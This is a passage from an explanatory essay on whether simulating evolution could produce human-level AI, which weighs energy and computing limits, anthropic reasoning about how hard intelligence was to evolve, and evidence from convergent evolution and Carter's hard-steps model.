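E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit means putting a memory cell into a standard state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. Afterwards nobody can tell from the cell which it was. Two possible states have become one, and since the total disorder of the world cannot decrease, the surroundings must become more disordered by absorbing heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

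If one floating-point operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumes, it needs at least 3 × 10^-19 to 3 × 10^-18 joules. Current chips use several hundred thousand to a few million times more. Even a computer at this limit would need 90,000 to 900,000 exajoules for the rerun that takes the least computation, or 150 to 1,500 years of world energy use. Cooling the computer lowers the limit, but on Earth a refrigerator would have to pump the heat out into warm surroundings, which would use as much energy as the cooling saved. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and can undo each of its steps, could in theory get below the limit, but nobody has built a large computer that works this way.

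So the 21 years of fivefold growth cannot happen on Earth with ordinary computing, however well engineers design the chips. Even the complete rerun of evolution that needs the least computation is therefore infeasible in practice, before counting the computation needed to simulate the environment.

Erdil used the same physics to estimate how much computation evolution could have performed. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. He allowed for the many bits in each FLOP, for real systems working far above the Landauer limit, and for most of the sunlight doing nothing useful for evolution. He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total is ten thousand times Cotra's figure and much rougher, because each allowance is a guessed reduction of two to five orders of magnitude.

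Erdil's approach does help interpret the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. If neurons had performed 4 × 10^51 FLOP, they would have used about a quarter of the sunlight the Earth absorbed in a billion years, even at the Landauer limit. The figure mostly reflects how hard it is for a digital computer to imitate a neuron in detail, rather than how much useful computing the neuron does.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower Erdil's upper bound by assuming that sunlight turned into computation no more efficiently than it does in a human brain. They report a bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that efficiency a billion years of sunlight would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Their bound must therefore depend on further deductions as well as the brain's efficiency.

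### Winfield's estimate

Winfield's *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* bases its estimate on an artificial creature instead of natural history. As for any evolutionary algorithm, Winfield multiplies the number of individuals by the number of generations by the resources needed for one test, which he measures in energy. A simple simulated robot with as many neurons as a nematode uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times more than a real animal of that size. Winfield reasons that a creature with a human's neurons and connections would use at least 10^10 to 10^12 times more than the robot, and estimates that simulating and testing one would take about 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplies by a million, a factor he calls very optimistic, to cover generations, individuals, competing species and failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of world energy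 use at the 2010 rate.

This is close to the energy needed for the least demanding rerun at the Landauer limit, but the two calculations have little in common. Winfield's estimate of the energy needed per creature now looks far too high. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, as Cotra assumes, then simulating one for 30 years takes 10^24 FLOP. Current chips could do this with 10^12 joules, a hundred thousand times less than Winfield allows. But his factor of a million is tiny by evolution's standards, since it would cover only a thousand generations of a thousand individuals, with no allowance for other species or failed runs.

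Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used. He added up the food energy of seven ancestral species, from single cells to early humans and their relatives, to get a lower bound of about 8,000 exajoules. His upper bound, the solar energy available to all living things, was 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. The bounds are nearly nine orders of magnitude apart, so they don't narrow the estimate much, but even the lower one is more than a decade of present world energy use.

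### A year is too short

Speed is also an obstacle to a one-year run. Simulations of neurons usually advance in steps of about a millisecond or less, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. To run a billion times faster than life, the computer would have to complete a one-millisecond step in a trillionth of a second. A single clock cycle on a modern chip takes hundreds of times longer than that. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a trillionth of a second, so distant parts of the computer could not exchange signals within a step.

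More chips would not make any one life pass faster. If each step took a millionth of a second, which would be very fast for a machine of this size, life would run a thousand times faster than in nature, and simulating a billion years of evolution would still take a million years. Rerunning evolution on a human timescale would therefore require shorter lives, many fewer generations or both, even if energy were free.

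### What an engineer could leave out

No engineer would repeat evolution exactly, because most of natural selection did nothing to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom name several kinds of waste:

- Much of selection acted on other traits. Hosts and parasites, for example, spend millions of years evolving defences and ways around them.
- Intelligence often did not pay. A bigger brain takes more energy and longer to mature, and learning is worth little to an animal that will probably be eaten next week.
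- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it cannot learn from the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- Populations get stuck on designs that every small change makes worse. An engineer could see this and get them moving again, or set a series of tests that become harder gradually.

A fitness test could also be much shorter than a lifetime. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, which was probably far more than an efficient search needs, and that animals often survived or died by luck.

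Some of these savings are smaller than they look. Skipping biochemistry saves an enormous amount of computation compared with simulating all life, but Shulman and Bostrom's total already leaves it out. Avoiding fatal mutations would save little if most of them kill embryos before a brain develops, because the total is based on a count of neurons. Simulating only humans could save far more. Before farming, fewer than 10^7 humans were alive at once, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total, so simulating a population of that size and no other animals would save seven orders of magnitude. But the other animals were food, predators and rivals, and without them selection for intelligence might be much weaker.

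Shulman and Bostrom say that the combined savings in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". Such a wide range is easy to get because savings multiply. Five savings, each between a factor of ten and a factor of 100,000, would together come to between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude. They may also interfere with each other, since a test that takes less computation may be less accurate, and the search would then need more generations. The history of life is little help, because biologists can estimate how many animals lived but not what share of selection favoured intelligence, or how quickly a well-designed search would have produced it. Measuring the saving directly would require knowing how much computation an efficient search needs to reach human-level intelligence, which is what the estimate is meant to establish.

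Whether the method is feasible depends on how many orders of magnitude can be saved. Saving 5 orders from the low total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP leaves 3 × 10^36. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce her anchor by this much. On current chips, the remaining computation would still take as much energy as the world uses in about 5,000 years. Saving 10 orders from the same total leaves 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which would take about 30 exajoules, or 5 percent of the world's annual energy use. This would be extremely expensive but within the resources humans could command. If 25 orders could be saved, a good laptop could evolve a human-level mind overnight, which is hard to believe. A saving that large is credible only at the upper end of the range, where it would reduce 4 × 10^51 FLOP to about the size of a large training run in 2025.

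By Winfield's method and Cotra's figure for a human brain, a million simulated upbringings of 30 years each would take 10^30 FLOP and about one exajoule, provided that simulating the world around them took little extra computation. That is only 2,000 times the computation used for Grok 4. Nobody knows whether a million trials would be anywhere near enough, or whether the programs would stop improving long before the trials were finished.

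## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence was easy to evolve

A million simulated upbringings might be enough if evolution produces intelligence easily, but not if it almost never does. Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The obvious evidence is that evolution produced it on the one planet we know well, but if it hadn't, we wouldn't exist to observe the failure.

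The statistician Abraham Wald dealt with a similar problem during the Second World War. To decide where to armour its aircraft, the military had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* uses this case to introduce biases that hide failures. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that arises because evidence is available only where observers exist.

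Such a bias can be large. In a simple model of Sandberg's, some planets suffer a disaster that usually leaves them uninhabitable. Suppose it strikes half of all planets and sterilises 90 percent of those. Observers can then evolve on the 50 percent of planets that escaped and the 5 percent that were struck but recovered. If these observers pooled their fossil records, they would find the disaster in 5 of every 55 histories and estimate its frequency at 9 percent instead of 50.

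The same applies to Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios, in which intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10^1000. In both, every civilisation can trace an unbroken line of ancestors back to the first cells, however many lines died out elsewhere. *The Future of Human Evolution* therefore concludes that life's long record of success on Earth does not support the idea that higher organisms were almost bound to arise. Whether this conclusion is right depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers disagree about.

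### God's Coin Toss

The disagreement is easiest to see in a case with known odds. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, you know how the setup works, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, which here can be everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. The number then counts as evidence:

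P(rooms 1 to 10 | heads) = 10/10 = 1

P(rooms 1 to 10 | tails) = 10/1000 = 1/100

P(heads | rooms 1 to 10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

So you should be about 99 percent sure of heads.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with SSA. Under this combination, you multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who would have exactly your evidence, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. Before you see your room number, heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1000 = 500, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once you have seen it, only the people in the first ten rooms share your evidence. There are ten of them either way, so both weights are 5 and the odds are even.

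| Rule | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads after |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Repeating the experiment many times would not settle which rule is right, because both rules then give even odds. In a thousand tosses, about 500 heads would put 5,000 people in the first ten rooms, and about 500 tails would put another 5,000 there. SSA gives even odds here because all these people exist and belong to the reference class. The rules differ only when a single toss decides how many people exist altogether. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is like a single toss, since it is presumably much the same on all similar planets and so affects the number of observers in the whole universe.

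### What each rule implies about evolution

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA supports the sceptical conclusion. Every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so our existence does not favour either possibility.

SSA does allow inferences from traits that were not necessary for observers to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it is initially equally likely that 1 percent or 100 percent of comparable inhabited planets have echolocating animals. Finding such animals on Earth then makes the 100 percent hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1 percent hypothesis. For the same reason, abilities that evolved more than once and the timing of major transitions can still be informative.

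SSA is neutral only if a theory on which life is rare still makes it likely that at least one intelligent observer exists, a condition Neal (2006) mentions in passing in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Suppose the universe contained only 10^22 living planets. If each had a 1 in 10^1000 chance of evolving intelligence, the chance of even one civilisation would be about 10^-978, and our existence would refute that scenario under either rule. The extreme scenario therefore requires a vastly larger universe. The universe may be that large, because the cosmological theories that Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, describes as most favoured imply an infinite world. A less extreme scenario, in which intelligence evolves on one in a billion living planets, doesn't require such a large universe.

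SIA gives a completely different result. If the two scenarios start out equally likely, easy evolution becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many more observers like us. Even if evidence from biology favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be about 10^976 to one in favour of easy evolution.

### Late arrival, an empty sky and simulated people

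*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) points out that SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers have the same information as we do. These are not necessarily the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. We know that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet this old.

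As a rough calculation, if intelligence depends on a single chance event that is equally likely at any time, the number of planets where it happens when it did here is highest for an average wait of 4.5 billion years. With an average wait of 450 million years, there would be about 800 times fewer such planets, because the event would have happened sooner on nearly all planets. With an average wait of 45 billion years, there would be only four times fewer. Our late arrival is therefore strong evidence against intelligence being very easy to evolve, but under SIA it is no evidence that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

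We also see no sign of aliens. If civilisations were common, one of them might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself noticeable. Neal writes the probability that someone with your memories exists as

p × exp(−fpV)

where p is the probability that such a person evolves if nobody interferes, f reflects how likely a civilisation is to interfere with others, and V measures the opportunities for interference across space and time. The exponential is the chance that no other civilisation did interfere. Raising p makes your existence more likely at first, but it also produces more potential intruders, and the best value is the one at which the expected number of intruders is one.

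In Neal's numerical example, this almost removes the effect of our existence on beliefs about a single step in evolution. He considers one factor in p, such as the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and starts with an average estimate of 0.111. Our existence raises the estimate to 0.137 if civilisations cannot interfere with one another, but leaves it at 0.111 if V is 10. But the example assumes that p is known to within a few orders of magnitude. When p is as small as 10^-1000, the exponential is practically 1 and the probability that we exist is proportional to p, so our existence is still strong evidence against this extreme scenario.

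SIA can also explain the empty sky without making intelligence rare. Perhaps interstellar travel is impossible, or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who initially gives such explanations only a 0.1 percent chance would end up strongly favouring them, because they allow many more observers in our position. This preserves the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

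The simulation argument adds a further complication. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation might create far more simulated people with our experiences than evolution ever produced. Under SIA, even a small initial credence in this possibility becomes near-certainty. The old, empty galaxy we observe might then be part of the simulation, and we could infer little from it about the real one.

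On this view, what matters is how much of the universe's computing material civilisations use, and one civilisation could use a great deal. Neal estimates that a species expanding at 1 percent of the speed of light would reach most of its galaxy in about 10 million years. A second civilisation in the same galaxy would add little, so SIA would support intelligence arising in every solar system and intelligence arising once in each galaxy almost equally. Shulman and Bostrom accept that intelligence could be "some orders of magnitude" rarer than once per solar system. They also observe that SIA would independently favour AI being feasible, since advanced AI makes huge simulated populations easier to produce. This last argument does not depend on evolution, and a reader who distrusts SIA has no reason to accept it.

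### Objections to SSA

SSA requires a reference class, and the answer can depend on which one we choose. In God's Coin Toss, restricting the class to people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms gives even odds instead of 100/101. For evolution, if the class included every animal with a nervous system, rather than only intelligent beings, finding oneself human would be far more surprising in a world where intelligence is rare, and SSA would strongly favour easy evolution. Neal objects that no fact about the world settles who belongs in the class, so the choice should not influence beliefs about the world.

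SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that, before taking this into account, you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. A random human is a thousand times as likely to have your birth rank if the total is 200 billion, so SSA with the class of all humans makes early extinction a thousand times as likely as the long future. Many people find it hard to believe that birth rank could be such strong evidence about the future. SIA gives more weight to larger populations, which exactly cancels this shift.

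Neal's own test uses imaginary star-beings, made of plasma and magnetic fields, a few of whom live in every star. Those in the Sun would exist whether or not humans had evolved. Suppose intelligent life evolves on half of all Earth-like planets according to one theory, and on one in a million according to another. Finding humans on Earth would make the first theory 500,000 times more credible to the star-beings, relative to the second. Humans using SSA, with only planet-dwellers in the reference class, would not change their minds, even after the two groups shared all their information. Putting both kinds of being in one class makes them agree, but their answer then depends on how many star-beings there are, which should have nothing to do with how easily intelligence evolves on planets.

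A defender of SSA could reply that the star-beings might have found an empty planet, while we could not have. That reply restates the selection effect but doesn't explain why two parties with the same information should disagree about biology. The example is a strong reason to doubt that our existence is worthless as evidence.

### Objections to SIA

SIA has its own problem, known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. If two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten, a philosopher who accepts SIA would favour the first by a trillion to one. The philosopher would then disregard almost any experiment against that theory, because the experiment would be more likely to be mistaken than the theory.

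Neal thinks the objection conflates two kinds of disagreement between theories, one about how densely observers are spread through the universe and the other about how large the universe is. The star-beings support SIA when the disagreement is about density, because there are equally many of them on both theories. When it is about size, the larger universe also has more star-beings, so they can't judge independently. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is a question of density, where SIA is easier to defend, though a factor of 10^1000 is still hard to accept without any fossil evidence.

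Infinite worlds are a worse problem. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) discusses a similar result, in which a reasoner becomes certain of an infinite universe without making any observations. This certainty also undermines SIA's conclusion about evolution, because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many observers like us whether intelligence evolves on most living planets or on 1 in 10^1000. Recovering the factor of 10^1000 requires comparing densities of observers instead of totals, and SIA by itself does not provide a way to do that.

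### Using all the evidence instead

Neal proposes dropping both rules. Under his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you judge each hypothesis by how likely it makes the existence of somebody with exactly your memories, ignoring the further fact that this person is you. Suppose you remember seeing the number 7 on your door in God's Coin Toss, and a person in that room has some tiny probability ε of sharing all your other memories. There is one room 7 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability that somebody has your memories is ε in both cases and the odds are even, as under SIA.

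The method needs no reference class, but it reaches the same conclusion as SIA about evolution. If intelligence evolves on 10^1000 times as many planets, someone with your memories is about 10^1000 times as likely to exist, as long as the universe is not so large that exact duplicates of you are likely. Neal calculates that even 10^1000 observers would be far too few to make duplicates likely. But in an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist, so the method provides no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for the time being, as people do in everyday life. This is sensible for most purposes, but less so when infinite universes are among the leading theories.

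Other writers are also divided. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, examined several arguments for SIA and judged them flawed or at best inconclusive. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality never compels us to assign particular probabilities to purely self-locating questions, such as which of several identical observers one is. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still presents the Presumptuous Philosopher as a problem for SIA and the reference class as a difficulty for SSA.

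Because the dispute is unresolved, it would be rash to treat hard evolution as refuted. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent credence in hard evolution and thinks SSA and SIA are equally likely to be the right rule. SSA leaves the credence at 50 percent and SIA reduces it to practically zero, so a simple average gives 25 percent. Averaging over rules is debatable, but SIA's huge factor against hard evolution cannot settle the question for someone who doubts SIA.

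### What a lucky planet would do to the computing cost

If intelligence evolves on a fraction q of planets with life, a programmer who reruns evolution would have to simulate 1/q planets on average to get one success. The table multiplies the lowest single-planet estimate, 3 × 10^41 FLOP for the brains alone, by 1/q.

| Planets that succeed | Average total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 × 10^42 |
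| 1 in a million | 3 × 10^47 |
| 1 in 10^11 (about once per galaxy) | 3 × 10^52 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 3 × 10^1041 |

Each factor of ten by which intelligence was less likely to evolve cancels a factor of ten that engineers save by leaving out evolution's waste. If intelligence evolves about once per galaxy, engineers would have to save 21 orders of magnitude, instead of 10, to bring the energy needed down to 5 percent of the world's annual use. SIA, the rule most favourable to the evolutionary argument, does not rule this out. It can make a success rate of 1 in 10^1000 very implausible, but evolutionary algorithms could still need more computing power than is feasible.

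The multiplication applies only to luck in the part of history that the simulation has to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect could hide luck at almost any stage, including the layout of the Solar System, the origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems. A programmer who starts with working simulated neurons does not have to wait for the origin of life, however improbable it was. Luck in the later development of brains would require much more computation, because the simulation is supposed to reproduce that development.

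Even there, saving partial successes would help. Suppose brains had to pass two independent obstacles, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each took half of the simulated history. Running complete histories would take a million attempts on average. A programmer who saved the first population to pass the first obstacle, and restarted from there, would need about 1,000 attempts at each half, which is as much computation as 1,000 complete histories. But the programmer would have to recognise that population as a success while it was still far from intelligent, and intelligence would still have to be able to evolve from it.

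## What the history of life shows about the difficulty

The selection effect can hide luck in the evolution of brains, but only in our own ancestry. A civilisation could exist without clever animals in other lineages, so even under SSA such animals are evidence about how hard traits are to evolve, just as echolocation is. If tool use or flexible learning were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would find them only in their own line. Convergent evolution, in which the same trait arises independently in separate lineages, therefore helps to show which parts of intelligence were hard to evolve.

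### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on three groups of animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Its other descendants include earthworms. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools.

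Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive rivals to protect hidden food. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

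The common ancestor of elephants and humans already had a mammal's brain, so elephants give evidence about only the last 100 million years of brain evolution. Octopuses, whose line split from ours much earlier, give evidence about nearly all of it.

Birds and mammals could still behave similarly because they inherited the same circuits. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined this possibility. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with corresponding roles in the sensory circuits formed at different times and in different regions, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Zaremba and colleagues found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many types of excitatory neuron have diverged. Hecker and colleagues found similar genetic switches in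 some bird and mammal neurons. Together, the studies suggest that similar circuits evolved twice, partly from the same inherited components.

### Shared ancestors and shared luck

Inherited components weaken the evidence. All these animals inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once. Neurons could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve, and the ancestor could also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

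The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver takes this further in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. Eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly, but only among eukaryotes, organisms with complex cells. Their repeated evolution may therefore show what eukaryotes can easily become but little about life in general. This is a strong argument against expecting humanlike aliens, but it matters less to an engineer who starts with working models of neurons, unless those models leave out something important.

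Another objection is that large brains may have evolved only because an asteroid ended the age of dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Some older compilations of fossil data suggest that brain size relative to body size hardly rose during that age and began to rise only afterward. Perhaps the disaster had to be severe enough to remove the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare the ancestors of today's birds and mammals. Crows, elephants and humans would then all owe their intelligence to the same lucky event. Octopuses might be an exception, but their soft bodies leave too few fossils to show how their brains grew. In any case, mass extinctions have happened roughly every 100 million years, so the luck may have been modest, and a programmer simulating evolution could remove the dinosaurs deliberately.

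It is harder to know whether other animals' brains could be extended to human level. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can extend one into a general mind. A crow's brain might have a similar limit. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists three possibilities that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, our ancestor may by great luck have had a brain design that could be extended, or a hard step may separate humans from crows, octopuses and chimpanzees.

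If the last stretch were easy, one might expect several species to have completed it. Shulman and Bostrom answer that the first species to do so tends to stop the others. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool user, and every other hominin is extinct. But Lineweaver, in an exchange of letters in Inference (2022), points out that evolution ran independently for tens of millions of years on continents with no human ancestors to stop it, and produced nothing like human intelligence. This is good evidence against a quick and reliable path from ordinary mammals to human-level minds. However, an average wait of several hundred million years, which is well within a planet's lifetime, would also explain these failures.

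### Carter's argument from timing

The dates of evolutionary events are separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth with how long the planet stays habitable. Biology determines how long evolution takes on average, and the Sun largely determines how long the planet stays habitable, so Carter saw no reason for these two times to be similar. Evolution would therefore probably need, on average, either far less time than is available or far more.

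If intelligence took far less time to evolve, on average, than a planet stays habitable, it should have appeared early in Earth's habitable period, but it appeared about four-fifths of the way through. Carter concluded that the average time is probably far longer than a planet's habitable life. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do usually produce it late. His argument assumes that, before we look at the evidence, the average time could be of almost any order of magnitude. Someone with independent reasons to expect a few billion years can reject that assumption.

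Carter attributed the long average time to hard steps, which are necessary transitions whose average wait is longer than the planet stays habitable. If a step has the same chance of happening in every million years and an average wait of β, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/β), which is close to t/β when t is much shorter than β. A step with an average wait of 100 billion years, for example, has about a 1 percent chance of happening in the first billion.

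If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance of finishing them all by time t is approximately

t^n / (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

The n! appears because n events at random times can fall in n! different orders, and only one of these is right. The chance of finishing by the end of the habitable period, T, is the same expression with T in place of t. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the chance of finishing by t, given success by T:

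P = (t/T)^n

All the waiting times cancel. The formula depends on how many hard steps there were and not on how hard they were.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) applies the model assuming that Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years so far, T is 5.5 billion years and t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, P = 0.8^7 = 0.21, so only 21 percent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The model also predicts an average leftover time of T/(n + 1), which can be compared with the 1.1 billion years Earth has left.

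| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

Carter originally proposed one or two hard steps because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years in total. Using shorter modern estimates of the habitable period, he suggested five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Other researchers have found that four fits best, or have accepted as many as 12. More than seven are still possible, since an event with a 21 percent chance is hardly surprising.

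The formula practically rules out one way intelligence could have been hard to evolve, through hundreds of hard steps between the first cells and humans. But it sets no limit on how improbable a single step was. One hard step that succeeds on 1 in 10^1000 planets fits the timing very well.

### Why hard steps look equally long

We can't identify the hardest steps in the history of life by how long they took. Hanson illustrated this with a person who has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. We hear only about the people who open all five within the hour, so even the hardest lock took less than an hour in every case we hear about.

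In these successful attempts, the first two locks still take nearly their usual times. The third takes 12 minutes on average, and the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, although one is ten times harder than the other. About 14 minutes are left at the end, on average. If the hardest lock were replaced with one that takes a million years on average, almost nobody would succeed, but the average times in successful attempts would hardly change.

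If someone has an hour to pick a lock that would usually take far longer, the lock is almost equally likely to open in any minute of that hour. If it does open, the time it took is therefore almost no guide to how hard it was. For the same reason, the billion years or more that complex cells took to evolve do not show that they were harder to evolve than something that took half as long.

Timing limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. If seven hard steps were necessary and our ancestors have only just completed the last one, the other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of those six fell within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is then less than 1 percent. It is about 9 percent for the last 70 million years, roughly the age of the primates, and 56 percent for the 560 million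 years since our last common ancestor with octopuses. So recent human evolution could have included one hard step, but is very unlikely to have included several.

Catastrophes make this limit less certain. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, find that the critical steps come faster towards the present if disasters affect complex life more than simple life. The growth of biological complexity over the past 500 million years might then include unrecognised hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom had considered a similar objection, that extinctions can undo earlier progress, but thought it mattered much less at plausible rates of catastrophe because longer periods also give evolution more chances to succeed.

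Some kinds of bad luck don't affect the dates of evolutionary steps. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* distinguishes steps that can be tried repeatedly from steps that can be tried only once. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible dead end of the second kind. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear might fill all the available niches and be impossible to extend. Few planets would then produce intelligence, and the timing on those that did would not be unusual.

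### An easy part and a hard part

*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes how a single recent hard step could have produced human intelligence. It divides intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which selection cannot find without extraordinary luck. In this scenario, our ancestors first had an early version of the easy module, working with a rough substitute for the hard one that solved many problems in a narrow domain. Then the real hard module appeared by chance in some chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to use it.

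The proposal would explain why human intelligence developed so fast after taking so long to appear. If it is right, engineers could improve the easy module but would have to copy the hard one from the brain.

The proposal would be much less plausible if our ancestors had acquired something else essential to human intelligence just before the lucky step, because the two events would be suspiciously close. The best candidate considered is the hand. By the proposal's estimates, the hand dates to 100 million years ago and Earth will remain suitable for trees for 600 million years. The gap between the hand and the lucky step is not very small compared with those 600 million years, so it does not count strongly against the proposal.

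A more serious problem is that nobody has identified the hard module. Language is the obvious candidate. Some linguists hold that language appeared suddenly and depends on one operation, combining two items into a set that can then be combined with others. Others think it evolved gradually through natural selection, as the eye did. The step could have been very hard if it required a rare combination of genes that had no separate benefits, but it probably wasn't if each partial ability was useful by itself.

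Most other abilities proposed as uniquely human have precursors in animals. Chimpanzees solve problems and seem to understand some of what others know. This doesn't rule out a hidden module, but that proposal fits the timing mainly because it was designed to, and the precursors make a sharp division between an easy part and a hard part less plausible.

### The case for rarity

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of assuming that the steps were hard and estimating how many there were, they choose four transitions and estimate the average wait for each. The four are the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. The method works as follows:

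1. Start with a very wide range of possible waits for each transition, in which every factor of ten is equally likely. The shortest is about the time a bacterium takes to divide.
2. For each combination of waits, calculate how likely the dates in the fossil and genetic record would be.
3. Divide this by the chance that all four transitions would finish while the Earth was habitable, because nobody observes the planets that failed.
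4. Use the result to update the initial probabilities.

Without the third step, extremely long waits would make the observed dates practically impossible. With it, the likelihood of the dates levels off at n!/L^n as the waits grow, where n is the number of transitions and L is the length of the habitable period. The dates are therefore evidence against very short waits but cannot rule out very long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the average waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

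The strength of this conclusion depends heavily on the longest wait that the initial range allows. Suppose a single transition took a billion years on a planet habitable for five billion. If the range ends at 100 billion years, the method gives about a 43 percent chance that the average wait exceeds the habitable period. If the range ends at 10^14 billion years, the same dates give a chance of about 88 percent.

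Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend the long range by pointing out that blind search can take an immense time. A protein chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, so it could never fold correctly by trying shapes at random. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected chains that are guided towards the right shape, but there was no such selection before life began. This is a good reason to take extreme luck seriously in the origin of life, but a weaker one in the case of brains, which evolved when natural selection was already at work.

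According to Lineweaver's review, the conclusion would no longer hold if life had emerged twice on Earth, if it had emerged within about 10 million years of the planet becoming habitable, or if the habitable period were ten times longer than expected. The conclusion also assumes that intelligence elsewhere needs transitions similar to those on Earth. Carl Sagan argued that many possible paths, each very unlikely, can together make intelligence likely. Engineers may have even more paths than nature, since their machines don't need sexual reproduction or complex cells.

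### The case that there were no hard steps

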